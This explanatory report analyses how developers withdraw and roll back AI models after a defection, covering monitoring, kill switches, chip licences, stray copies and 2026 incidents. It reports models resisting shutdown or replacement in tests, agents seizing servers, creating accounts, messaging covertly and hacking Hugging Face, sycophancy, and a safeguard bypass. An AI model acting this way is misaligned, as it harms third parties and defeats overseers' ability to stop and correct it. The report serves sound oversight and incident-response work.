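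The developer also has to stop its internal use of the model, which may include using it as a monitor. Axios reports that Anthropic relies on AI to monitor AI. Withdrawing a suspect model also switches off any monitor that runs on it, and casts doubt on that monitor's earlier reports that nothing was wrong. The developer therefore needs to move its monitoring to a different model before it stops the suspect one.

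Finally, someone has to confirm that no copy of the model is still running. The evidence should come from sources the model could not have changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and checking their reports with several independent monitoring systems. An investigator could also look at how busy the chips are and how much data is leaving the building, which false logs would not alter.

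Even careful confirmation leaves doubt when a model runs at many sites. Suppose it runs at 200 sites and each report that it has stopped is correct 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it has stopped at all 200 sites is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If each report is correct 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 82%. After a large withdrawal, people should expect a few copies to be still running and keep looking for them.

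Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. Partly for this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown controls outside the agent's own reasoning, as privileges of the system that runs it. In the sequence above, the gateway and the server commands meet this condition if the model cannot access the accounts that operate them. A developer that uses its own model to administer its servers might not meet the condition.

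### Copies out of reach

A developer that has published a model's weights can remove the download page, and cloud companies can refuse to host the model, but neither step affects the copies people already have. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI is on phones, laptops and company networks, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, in IT Brew, compares a universal AI off switch to shutting down the internet worldwide.

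The largest models are too big for a laptop, which limits where a copy can run. But Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on new machines faster than people can find it and order a shutdown.

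Stolen weights are in one respect harder to recall than published ones, because a thief will hide the copy and ignore warnings. Most people who download a published model don't want it to attack them, and many would delete it after a credible warning.

The danger depends on access as well as the number of copies. The bank's agent is dangerous because the bank has given it access to accounts, which a stolen copy on a thief's computer doesn't have. If the harm depends on access that customers have given, withdrawing the hosted model could remove much of the danger even with thousands of copies still in circulation. It would remove much less if the model can hack its way in. Vermeer told Hall that local measures could have dealt with the incidents seen so far. He has also studied a speculative answer to worse ones, "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down a rogue system and disrupt it.

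### Effects that outlast the model

An agent's actions have results that no longer depend on the model, such as a changed record, a new user account, a program that runs every night or a message that someone has read. Shutting down the model stops it from making further decisions, but the nightly program still runs and the new account still works. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, says that shutting down an agent that has already carried out a cyberattack does nothing about the weaknesses it found, the tools it built or its foothold in the target's network.

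Some effects are easy to reverse in principle but awkward to reverse in practice. Suppose the bank's agent corrupts customer records at 2:10 a.m. and staff notice at noon. The bank can restore its 2:00 a.m. backup, but it then loses every genuine change since, including payments customers made that morning. To undo only the agent's changes, it needs a record of who made each one, which may be misleading if the agent worked through another program's account. Other effects, such as the disclosure of private data, cannot be reversed at all.

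*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever controls the environment where an agent acts responsible for halting it and, where necessary, reversing its effects. This may be the company that deployed the agent or the platform that hosts it. The division is reasonable because the model's developer usually can't see a customer's databases, let alone repair them. Withdrawing a model therefore leaves thousands of customers to clean up separately, and each needs to know what its own agents did.

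The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to rate each kind of action an agent can take by its likely impact and by how easily someone can reverse it, and to require human approval where mistakes would be serious. This would reduce the work left after a shutdown. For example, an agent that can only draft payments leaves drafts behind when it stops, rather than completed payments that someone has to reverse.

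### Chips that need a licence

Most of the difficulties above come from having to find the copies. A control built into the chips could avoid that, because hidden copies need chips too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) argues that computing power is a particularly effective point for intervening in AI, compared with data and algorithms.

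In the same year the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a chip that works only with valid authorisation, which it calls an operating license, as Axios describes. Data centres would have to renew the licence keys periodically to keep their chips unlocked, according to Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), which opposes the idea and compares it to a RAND proposal for "offline licensing". HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes how a design of this type could work:

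1. A small extra processor beside the main chip holds a certificate, which serves as the licence.
2. A regulator updates the certificate at intervals.
3. If the regulator revokes it, the chip can no longer be used in the normal way.
4. If someone tampers with the chip to get around the check, the chip disables itself.

If chips need renewable licences to run, a regulator can shut down a hidden data centre without sending it a stop signal. It declines to renew, and the chips there stop when their licences run out. But a licence covers a chip, not a model, so unless the regulator knows which chips are running the suspect model, it has to stop other people's work as well.

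The licence period decides how fast this is. In the earlier example, the lead time averages ten days. If a warning arrives at a random point in a licence period of T days, a given chip stops in time with probability (10/T)(1 − e^(−T/10)). That is 32% for a 30-day licence, 72% for a weekly one and 95% for a daily one. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip should stop unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. But then an interruption of a few minutes in the signal would halt every chip that depends on it, including those in hospitals and banks.

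Other proposals restrict chips without licensing them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on connections between chips among the controls authorities could apply at data centres. The Center for Data Innovation describes a related option, "fixed set", which would let American companies export small groups of chips but make it harder for buyers to combine many into a supercomputer. This would not stop a model that is already running, though it might reduce the number of places where a large stolen model could run.

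In late 2026 the operating licence is still a proposal. Axios reports that, according to CNAS, existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips include it. The Indian Express (2026) notes that redesigning chips for this purpose could take years, because the change must not reduce their performance. Chips already installed would presumably still lack the technology.

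The nearest thing to a mandate in the US is the Chip Security Act. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an August opinion article in CyberScoop, says the bill would require a kill switch in the chips themselves and is gaining support for inclusion in this year's defence authorisation act. The article argues against the bill, however, and a requirement that chips report their location, for example, would fall well short of a licence. Nvidia launched a hardware-level product called Sentry on 28 September, but IT Brew says it is meant to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries, which is different from licensing the chip.

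### A switch as a target

A control that can stop a model everywhere is also useful to anyone who wants to cause an outage. Marlin, who supports the House bill in principle, warned in Computer Weekly that criminals could steal the switch, fake an order to use it or hold it for ransom. A switch in the chips carries the same danger, and HotHardware adds that repressive governments could use it to shut down projects they dislike.

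The CyberScoop article compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. In 1994 researchers found a serious flaw that unauthorised people could exploit. The article concedes that the comparison has limits, because the Clipper Chip put the secrecy of messages at risk, while a kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk. A developer can usually restart a model, whereas stolen messages cannot be made secret again. But an attacker could choose the worst moment for an outage, and power grids or payment systems that rely on the model might fail before it was restarted.

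Marlin's own answer is strong authentication and auditing, so that only authorised people can use the switch and every use leaves a record. One common way to do this is to split the authority. Suppose a single official holds the key, can respond within an hour 80% of the time, and has a 5% chance of having it stolen. If three such people hold keys, any two are required, and their failures are independent, at least two can respond within an hour about 90% of the time, and the chance that a thief gets two keys is about 0.7%. The figures are less favourable if all three keep their keys on systems that the same attacker, or the same model, can break into.

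Another reply is that the switches already exist. A developer can close its programming interface today, and so can an attacker who takes over its administrative accounts. As Computer Weekly describes the House bill, developers would maintain the means of shutdown and the government would order them to use it, so an attacker would still have to deceive or break into each company separately. The objection applies more strongly to chip licences, because one authority's keys would control equipment belonging to many companies, and either an attack or an error in issuing licences could stop that equipment.

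The strength of the objection depends on how much the switch adds to the risk. In the earlier example, preparation raised the value of a warning by 2.76, on a scale where a correlated defection does 100 units of harm. If a malicious shutdown does 10 units of harm, preparation is still worthwhile as long as it adds less than about a 28% chance of such a shutdown over the period. If an attacker picks the worst moment and the harm is 50 units, the limit is about 5.5%. A well-guarded switch at one developer could plausibly stay below that limit. Misuse of a master key to every advanced chip would do far more harm, so the tolerable chance of theft would be correspondingly smaller.

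## What can a developer roll back to?

When a developer withdraws a model, rolling back to an earlier version is often the quickest way to restore most of what its customers lost. The developer needs a stored copy of that version, enough computing capacity to serve it, software that still works with it, and a reason to trust it more than the model it replaces. The copy and the capacity are usually easy to find, but after an early defection it is hard to find a reason to trust the earlier version, because it may have the same fault.

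### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI carried out a rollback in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a model in its chat app ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
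- Sunday 27 April: after two days of watching early use and feedback, staff concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

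The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI needed three of them to recognise the fault.

OpenAI's testing had missed the sycophancy. None of its pre-release tests measured it, the model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went with the users' verdict, which it later called the wrong decision. Its early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of these changes rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

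OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was an easy case because ordinary users could see the fault, it had become much worse with a single update, and the previous version had been serving the public days earlier. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the restored version probably still had the fault to a lesser degree. That was acceptable for flattery, but a developer could not fall back to a model that steals passwords, even if it did so half as often as its successor.

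### Old models in storage and in service

Keeping a copy of a model costs little. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. The commitment does not mention training data, unreleased intermediate versions or the base models behind the company's products, and investigators might need all of these to find out where a fault began.

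Anthropic gave a safety reason, among others, for promising to preserve model weights. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 tried to avoid being taken offline and replaced, and it took misaligned actions when the scenario left it no other way to do so. A rollback also replaces a model, so a model that expects one might resist and make the rollback harder to carry out. Preserving the weights makes the replacement reversible, which Anthropic hopes will make models less likely to resist.

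Customers can't use a model that exists only in storage. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, so it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice, and their requests fail after the retirement date. Claude Opus 4.1, which has the date 5 August 2025 in its name, was retired on 5 August 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is due to be retired on 30 November 2026.

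Claude Opus 3 is the one partial exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not committed to doing the same for other models.

OpenAI also removes old models. It took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite protests from some users, and GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Both remained available in the API at that point. Later that year, OpenAI announced that it would shut down a set of older models in the API too, to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model, according to *Deprecation notice*, a copy of its email on its developer forum.

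Retirement rarely removes the version just before the current one, and Anthropic still listed about fifteen active models in October 2026. But retirement does remove older versions, which are the most likely to predate a fault. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud also set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models, so the version a developer chooses for a rollback may be missing from one platform, and a version the developer has retired may still be available on another.

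Capacity is less of a problem than the retirements suggest. Anthropic's difficulty is the cost of serving many models at once, but in a rollback the earlier model replaces the suspect one and can run on the same machines. There could still be a shortage if the earlier model is less efficient. If it needs 1.5 times as much computing per answer, those machines can handle only two-thirds of the requests, and the developer has to ration them or send customers to rivals with spare capacity.

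### Old versions among new software

Programs written for one version of a model may not work with another. For example, Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject requests that change the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. This causes more trouble for customers who upgrade than for those who go back, since a program that omits the setting should work with either version. A rollback is more disruptive for customers who have built agents around abilities that the older model lacks, because the agents will do the job badly even if their requests still succeed.

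An old version can also be dangerous in surroundings that have changed since it last ran. The classic example comes from Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated its failure of 1 August 2012, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs it:

1. Knight's order-routing servers still held a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.
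2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a marker on incoming orders, that had once switched Power Peg on.
3. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached that server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled.

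In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

Meanwhile, staff tried a rollback. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. The older code had been harmless for years only because no order carried the flag. Knight needed to disconnect the system from the market, but the SEC found that it had given staff no clear guidance on when to do so. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

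The same could happen with an AI model. Suppose the bank in the earlier example let its agent read accounts but not make payments when the previous version was in use, and has since allowed payments. After a rollback, the previous version would be able to make payments, which nobody has tested it doing. It is therefore safer for a developer or customer to stop the suspect model first and reconnect the older one only after testing it with the current permissions.

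Withdrawing a faulty file also may not repair the machines that received it, as CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 showed. CrowdStrike is a security company whose software runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent this software a configuration file with 21 fields when the software expected 20, and Windows machines that loaded the file crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had affected an estimated 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

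Many of those machines crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file. Staff had to repair them by hand, and encrypted machines sometimes needed a recovery key as well. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers and experts to help. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) dates the first automated repairs to 22 July. By 24 July, the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97% of its level in the week before the failure, and by 29 July to about 99%. These percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so the recovery rate among affected machines was lower. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the insurance provider Parametrix, estimates a direct loss of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

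CrowdStrike's customers could already keep some machines one or two versions behind on the sensor software, but the faulty file came through a separate channel for urgent updates, where they had no such choice. AI customers may face a similar gap if they can stay on a dated version of a model while the developer changes its filters or instructions for everyone.

A hosted model is easier to replace than CrowdStrike's file, and OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in a day without touching anyone's computer. But a rollback does not repair what an agent has already changed on a customer's systems, just as replacing CrowdStrike's file did not repair the machines that had crashed.

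### Whether the earlier version has the same fault

CrowdStrike could tell good copies of its file from bad ones by their timestamps, because it knew exactly when the error had entered. After a defection, a developer knows when the model misbehaved, but the fault may be months older, so the date on a stored model doesn't show whether the model is sound. A digital fingerprint can show that nobody has altered the file since the developer stored it, but the fault may already have been in it by then.

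How far back a developer must go depends on when in training the fault arose. OpenAI says it updates its models by taking a pre-trained base model, training it on good answers written by people or existing models, and then rewarding it for answers that score well. Several successive versions may come from one base model and be trained with mostly the same rewards.

| Where the fault entered | What probably shares it | What to go back to |
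|---|---|---|
| The latest update | The current version and anything made with it | The previous version |
| A reward or set of answers used in several updates | Every version trained with it | The last version trained without it |
| The base model | Every version built on that base | A model with a different base |
| Data or methods that the developer always uses | Perhaps all of the developer's models | A rival's model, ordinary software or human staff |

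If the developer doesn't know where the fault came from, it has to go back past every plausible origin. Suppose investigators think there is a 60% chance that the fault came from the latest update, 25% from an earlier reward, 10% from the base model and 5% from the developer's general methods. The previous version then has a 60% chance of being free of the fault, the last version trained without the suspect reward has an 85% chance, and a model with a different base has a 95% chance.

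These odds can make a rollback worse than having no model at all. In the earlier example, where the shutdown worked 80% of the time, a warning was worth 3.81 if the shutdown cost 2 and 3.05 if it cost 10. Suppose the shutdown costs only 2 because an earlier version takes over the work, and the response fails if that version has the fault too. If the earlier version is sound with probability p, the warning is worth 4p − 0.19. At 60% that is 2.21, which is less than 3.05, so the developer would do better to withdraw the model and leave customers with nothing. The rollback is better only if p is above 81%. The version with an 85% chance is just above that, but older models also do the work less well, which raises the cost and could cancel the advantage.

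Developers can raise p by gathering evidence about the earlier version. The best evidence is a known cause. If investigators trace the fault to one reward, any version the developer trained before introducing that reward, and without data from affected models, is free of the fault. This requires complete training records and a correct account of the cause. OpenAI called its explanation of the GPT-4o fault an early assessment.

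Investigators can also replay the incident many times in a closed test environment, giving the earlier version the same documents, tools and requests that the defecting copy received. Suppose the suspect model defects in 20 of 1,000 replays and the earlier version in none. If the earlier version also had a 2% defection rate, the chance of seeing no defections would be about two in a billion. But zero in 1,000 is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 defections in a million such situations. The test is also uninformative if the suspect model behaves well, since it may have recognised the replays as a test, and the earlier version might do the same.

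A third source is the earlier version's record in use. In the earlier example, a fault that shows up in one in a million sessions has about a 5% chance of going unseen through three million sessions. If monitoring catches only half of the cases, that chance rises to about 22%, and the developer needs six million sessions for the same confidence. This record can't rule out misbehavior that would appear only under a condition that has never occurred.

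### What the suspect model helped to make

Developers use models to write code, produce training data, adjust settings and train their successors, and this work remains after they remove a model. This contamination can bring a fault back after a rollback.

A harmless case at OpenAI shows one way that this can happen. Its models began to mention goblins and other creatures more often, and use of the word "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and later training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI explained that such spread is especially likely when developers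 reuse a model's answers as training data.

In March OpenAI retired the personality, and goblin mentions fell sharply in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had the habit too, because it had started training before the company found the cause, according to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*. OpenAI resorted to instructing it never to mention goblins. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is free of a fault because it was released after the repair, or before the fault appeared.

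The case is only modest evidence about defections, because it concerns a quirk of style and OpenAI's account is the only one. A disposition to act against operators might spread less readily through training data than a favourite metaphor. It would also be much harder to notice than the metaphor, which staff can track by counting mentions of goblins.

The diagram shows an invented example. A developer made Version 1 and Version 2 from the same base model. Staff then used Version 2 to write training answers for Version 3, code for the company's monitoring software, and settings that control who may use its servers. Later, a copy of Version 2 defected.

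```
Base model --+--> Version 1
             |
             +--> Version 2 (suspect) --+--> training answers --> Version 3

|

+--> code --> monitoring software

|

+--> settings --> server access rules
```

Everything the arrows lead to from Version 2 is suspect, because Version 2 helped make it. The base model is also suspect because the fault may have come from it, and so is Version 1, which has the same base model.

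| Item | What to do |
|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Rebuild it from the last copy without Version 2's code, or have people review that code |
| Server access rules | Restore a copy from before Version 2 could change them, then reapply later changes that people can explain |
| Base model | Check it for the fault, and if it is the source, stop using every version built on it |
| Version 1 | Check it by replaying the incident before using it as the fallback |
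| Training answers | Discard them |
| Version 3 | Keep it out of service and train it again without those answers |

The monitoring software comes first because people will use its reports to judge everything else. The access rules are also urgent because, if Version 2 loosened one, an intruder or another model could take advantage of it even after Version 2 is gone. Version 3 can wait, provided nobody puts it into service, but if it is the newest and most capable model, the developer will be tempted to move customers forward to it.

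Checking code is slow. If Version 2 wrote 300,000 lines and a reviewer can read 300 an hour, the review takes 1,000 hours, or one working week for 25 people. The lead time in the earlier example has about a 50% chance of running out by then. Another model could review the code faster, but its review can be trusted only if it does not share the fault. Good records shorten the work more safely. If they identify every line that Version 2 wrote, and a tenth of those lines affect logins, monitoring or the release of new models, the same 25 people can review that tenth, the most dangerous part, in four hours and leave the rest for later.

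## How fast were models withdrawn or paused in 2026?

Most of the response times so far have been assumptions, but two episodes in 2026 provide observed ones. In June, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from every customer in one evening, after the US government ordered it to restrict them. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find out that its agents were responsible. The June case covers only the time from order to shutoff, while the July case also covers detection and diagnosis, which took much longer.

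### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government heard of their report. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), a State of AI newsletter article, traces the warning to a chief executive's call to the Treasury Secretary. If that is right, the government was warned through personal contact and not through any reporting channel.

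On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the letter required US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, and it raised legal questions about using export controls in this way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern and covered the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

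### How long the shutoff took

Fable 5 stopped answering at least one customer 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. That figure comes from the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post that repeats the title of Anthropic's announcement. He ran a script that sent the model a short greeting about once a minute and logged the reply. Together with notices from the companies involved, his log gives this sequence for the evening, in Eastern time:

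- 5:21 pm: the order reached Anthropic.
- 8:50 pm: Anthropic's status page announced that it had suspended access, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the notice.
- 9:01 pm: Willison could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's chat app and its coding tool.
- 9:26 pm: Amazon told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves this notice.
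- 9:59 pm: Anthropic's programming interface refused Willison's request, one minute after accepting the previous one.

The 4 hours and 38 minutes include reading the letter, deciding what it required and writing a public statement, so the technical work was probably quicker. But it was slower than the notices implied, since the model kept answering at least one customer for 69 minutes after the status page announced the suspension. An official who checked the page at nine o'clock would have believed that the withdrawal was complete. Willison's log covers only one account, so others may have lost access earlier or later.

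It is harder to establish whether the resellers' copies stopped at the same moment. Amazon's notice came 33 minutes before Willison's cut-off, but it reports a request to revoke access, not the time the last session ended. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot coding assistant offered Fable 5, suspended the model across all its products on the same date. The State of AI lists Microsoft's Foundry platform among the services that lost the model "at once". The main resellers therefore seem to have acted the same evening, but they could have done so an hour or more apart.

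The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to check whether any provider was still sending their requests to the suspended models through managed services or secondary platforms. The firm did not cite a case of this, but its advice shows that customers could not take the developer's announcement as proof that their own software had stopped using the models.

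Anthropic described the withdrawal as disabling the models for its customers. It presumably still ran Fable 5 internally, since it built and tested a new safeguard for the model over the next two weeks.

### What customers lost and what they used instead

Fable 5 was three days old, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, although Anthropic described it as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. GitHub was still rolling it out gradually, and GitHub's business customers could use it only if an administrator had switched it on. Customers did lose some efficiency, since in GitHub's internal tests of long coding tasks, Fable 5 had done equivalent work with fewer steps and less text than Anthropic's earlier top models.

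Anthropic already had a substitute for Fable 5. All other Claude models stayed available, and when the programming interface refused Willison's request, the error message listed Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to use instead. Anthropic had been sending Fable 5's blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, since the launch. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced the general availability of Claude on Foundry on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended.

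Customers' software did not always switch models automatically. Willison's script failed until someone changed the model's name in it. The State of AI says that sessions in progress began to fail while new requests quietly fell back to another model, so the effect probably varied between products. Some companies may not have known they were using Fable 5, because their software automatically adopted the newest model. Greenberg Traurig suggested that customers look for such settings and check their contracts, data rules and validation procedures before moving work to a substitute.

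Opus 4.8 itself began returning errors at 10:03 that evening, four minutes after Willison's cut-off, and recovered within 12 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The notice gives no cause. A rush of displaced customers would explain the errors, but IsDown also lists errors on Opus 4.8 on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 was released.

Opus 4.8 was an acceptable fallback because the complaint was about Fable 5's safeguards. But Anthropic tested several of its older models and found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same weaknesses as Fable 5, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, so its tests are not neutral. If the results are right, the order moved customers to models that could do what had worried the government.

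### How the models came back

Restoring Fable 5 took about a hundred times as long as withdrawing it. On 26 June, 14 days after the order, the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations that GovConWire says operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 may have come back first because it had a short list of users whose identity officials could check. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

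Resellers quickly restored access too. The Japanese technology company Classmethod found Fable 5 working on Amazon's Bedrock platform on 1 July, according to its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), and GitHub re-enabled the model the same day. Google Cloud and Microsoft customers had access soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

During the 19-day suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspect ones. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. Nobody had to find a fault in the weights, establish which other models shared it or retrain a model. A suspension after a defection would probably last much longer because it could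 require that work.

### OpenAI's response in July

No authority told OpenAI that something was wrong. Its staff had to work it out from alerts, and the first ones came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

- About 26 May: an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, and the staff on call advised that they need not stop it.
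- 5 July: a second alert followed the failure of an internal server. Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, and OpenAI took it offline that day.
- 7 July: after repairs, the tests resumed.
- 11 to 13 July: the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
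- 19 July: a third alert pointed to unusual activity in another run of the same test.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, told Hugging Face and began containment. It told the public the next day.

The alert that exposed the attack came eight days after it began, and the first containment followed about a day later. Counted from an earlier alert on 27 June, the delay was 23 days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the longer delay, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

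The staff on call had most of the relevant facts on 27 June. They knew that agents were behaving in ways nobody intended and which test was responsible. They judged that this didn't require a stop, perhaps because a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce suspicious activity. The warning was true, but its value under the formula is zero because staff dismissed it.

An immediate stop might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI paused the tests in early July and restarted them two days later, after repairing the server. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' communication with each other. OpenAI did not require an explanation of the agents' conduct before restarting the tests, and the attack began four days after the restart.

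Hugging Face had less information than OpenAI but acted sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said on Thursday 16 July that the company had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI was still running the test on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

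Outsiders have checked only part of this timeline. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Information about the alerts before that week and the containment after it comes largely from OpenAI, although Hugging Face's disclosure independently confirms that Hugging Face went public first.

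### Stopping every copy of the research model

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never meant to release. Because it had no customers or resellers, it should have been about as easy to withdraw as a capable model can be, but OpenAI still took nine days to stop the last copy it has reported.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six computing environments that the agents had created and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. That day OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from the environment. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived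 from it.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model. The next day it shut down another version from the same family that had been handling little traffic. Copies like this are easy to overlook because monitoring for heavy use does not detect them. Earlier arithmetic suggested that a large withdrawal would probably leave a few copies running, and in this case a single company missed one even though it was looking for it.

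OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the attack, and says the incident did not affect the availability of its products. It argues that customers' copies run under different conditions, because the test had switched off the model's usual safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is a reasonable ground for keeping the model in service, since copies with the same weights behave alike only in similar situations. But OpenAI ran the new test itself, and the result may not carry over to agents that customers build with their own software and instructions.

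### The training pauses

Stopping a model's training is a weaker measure than withdrawing the model, because it prevents a more capable version but doesn't affect copies already running. OpenAI took a similar step on 7 August, when it slowed work on Astra, its next major model, because of the model's hacking abilities. Astra had played no part in the attack, and OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

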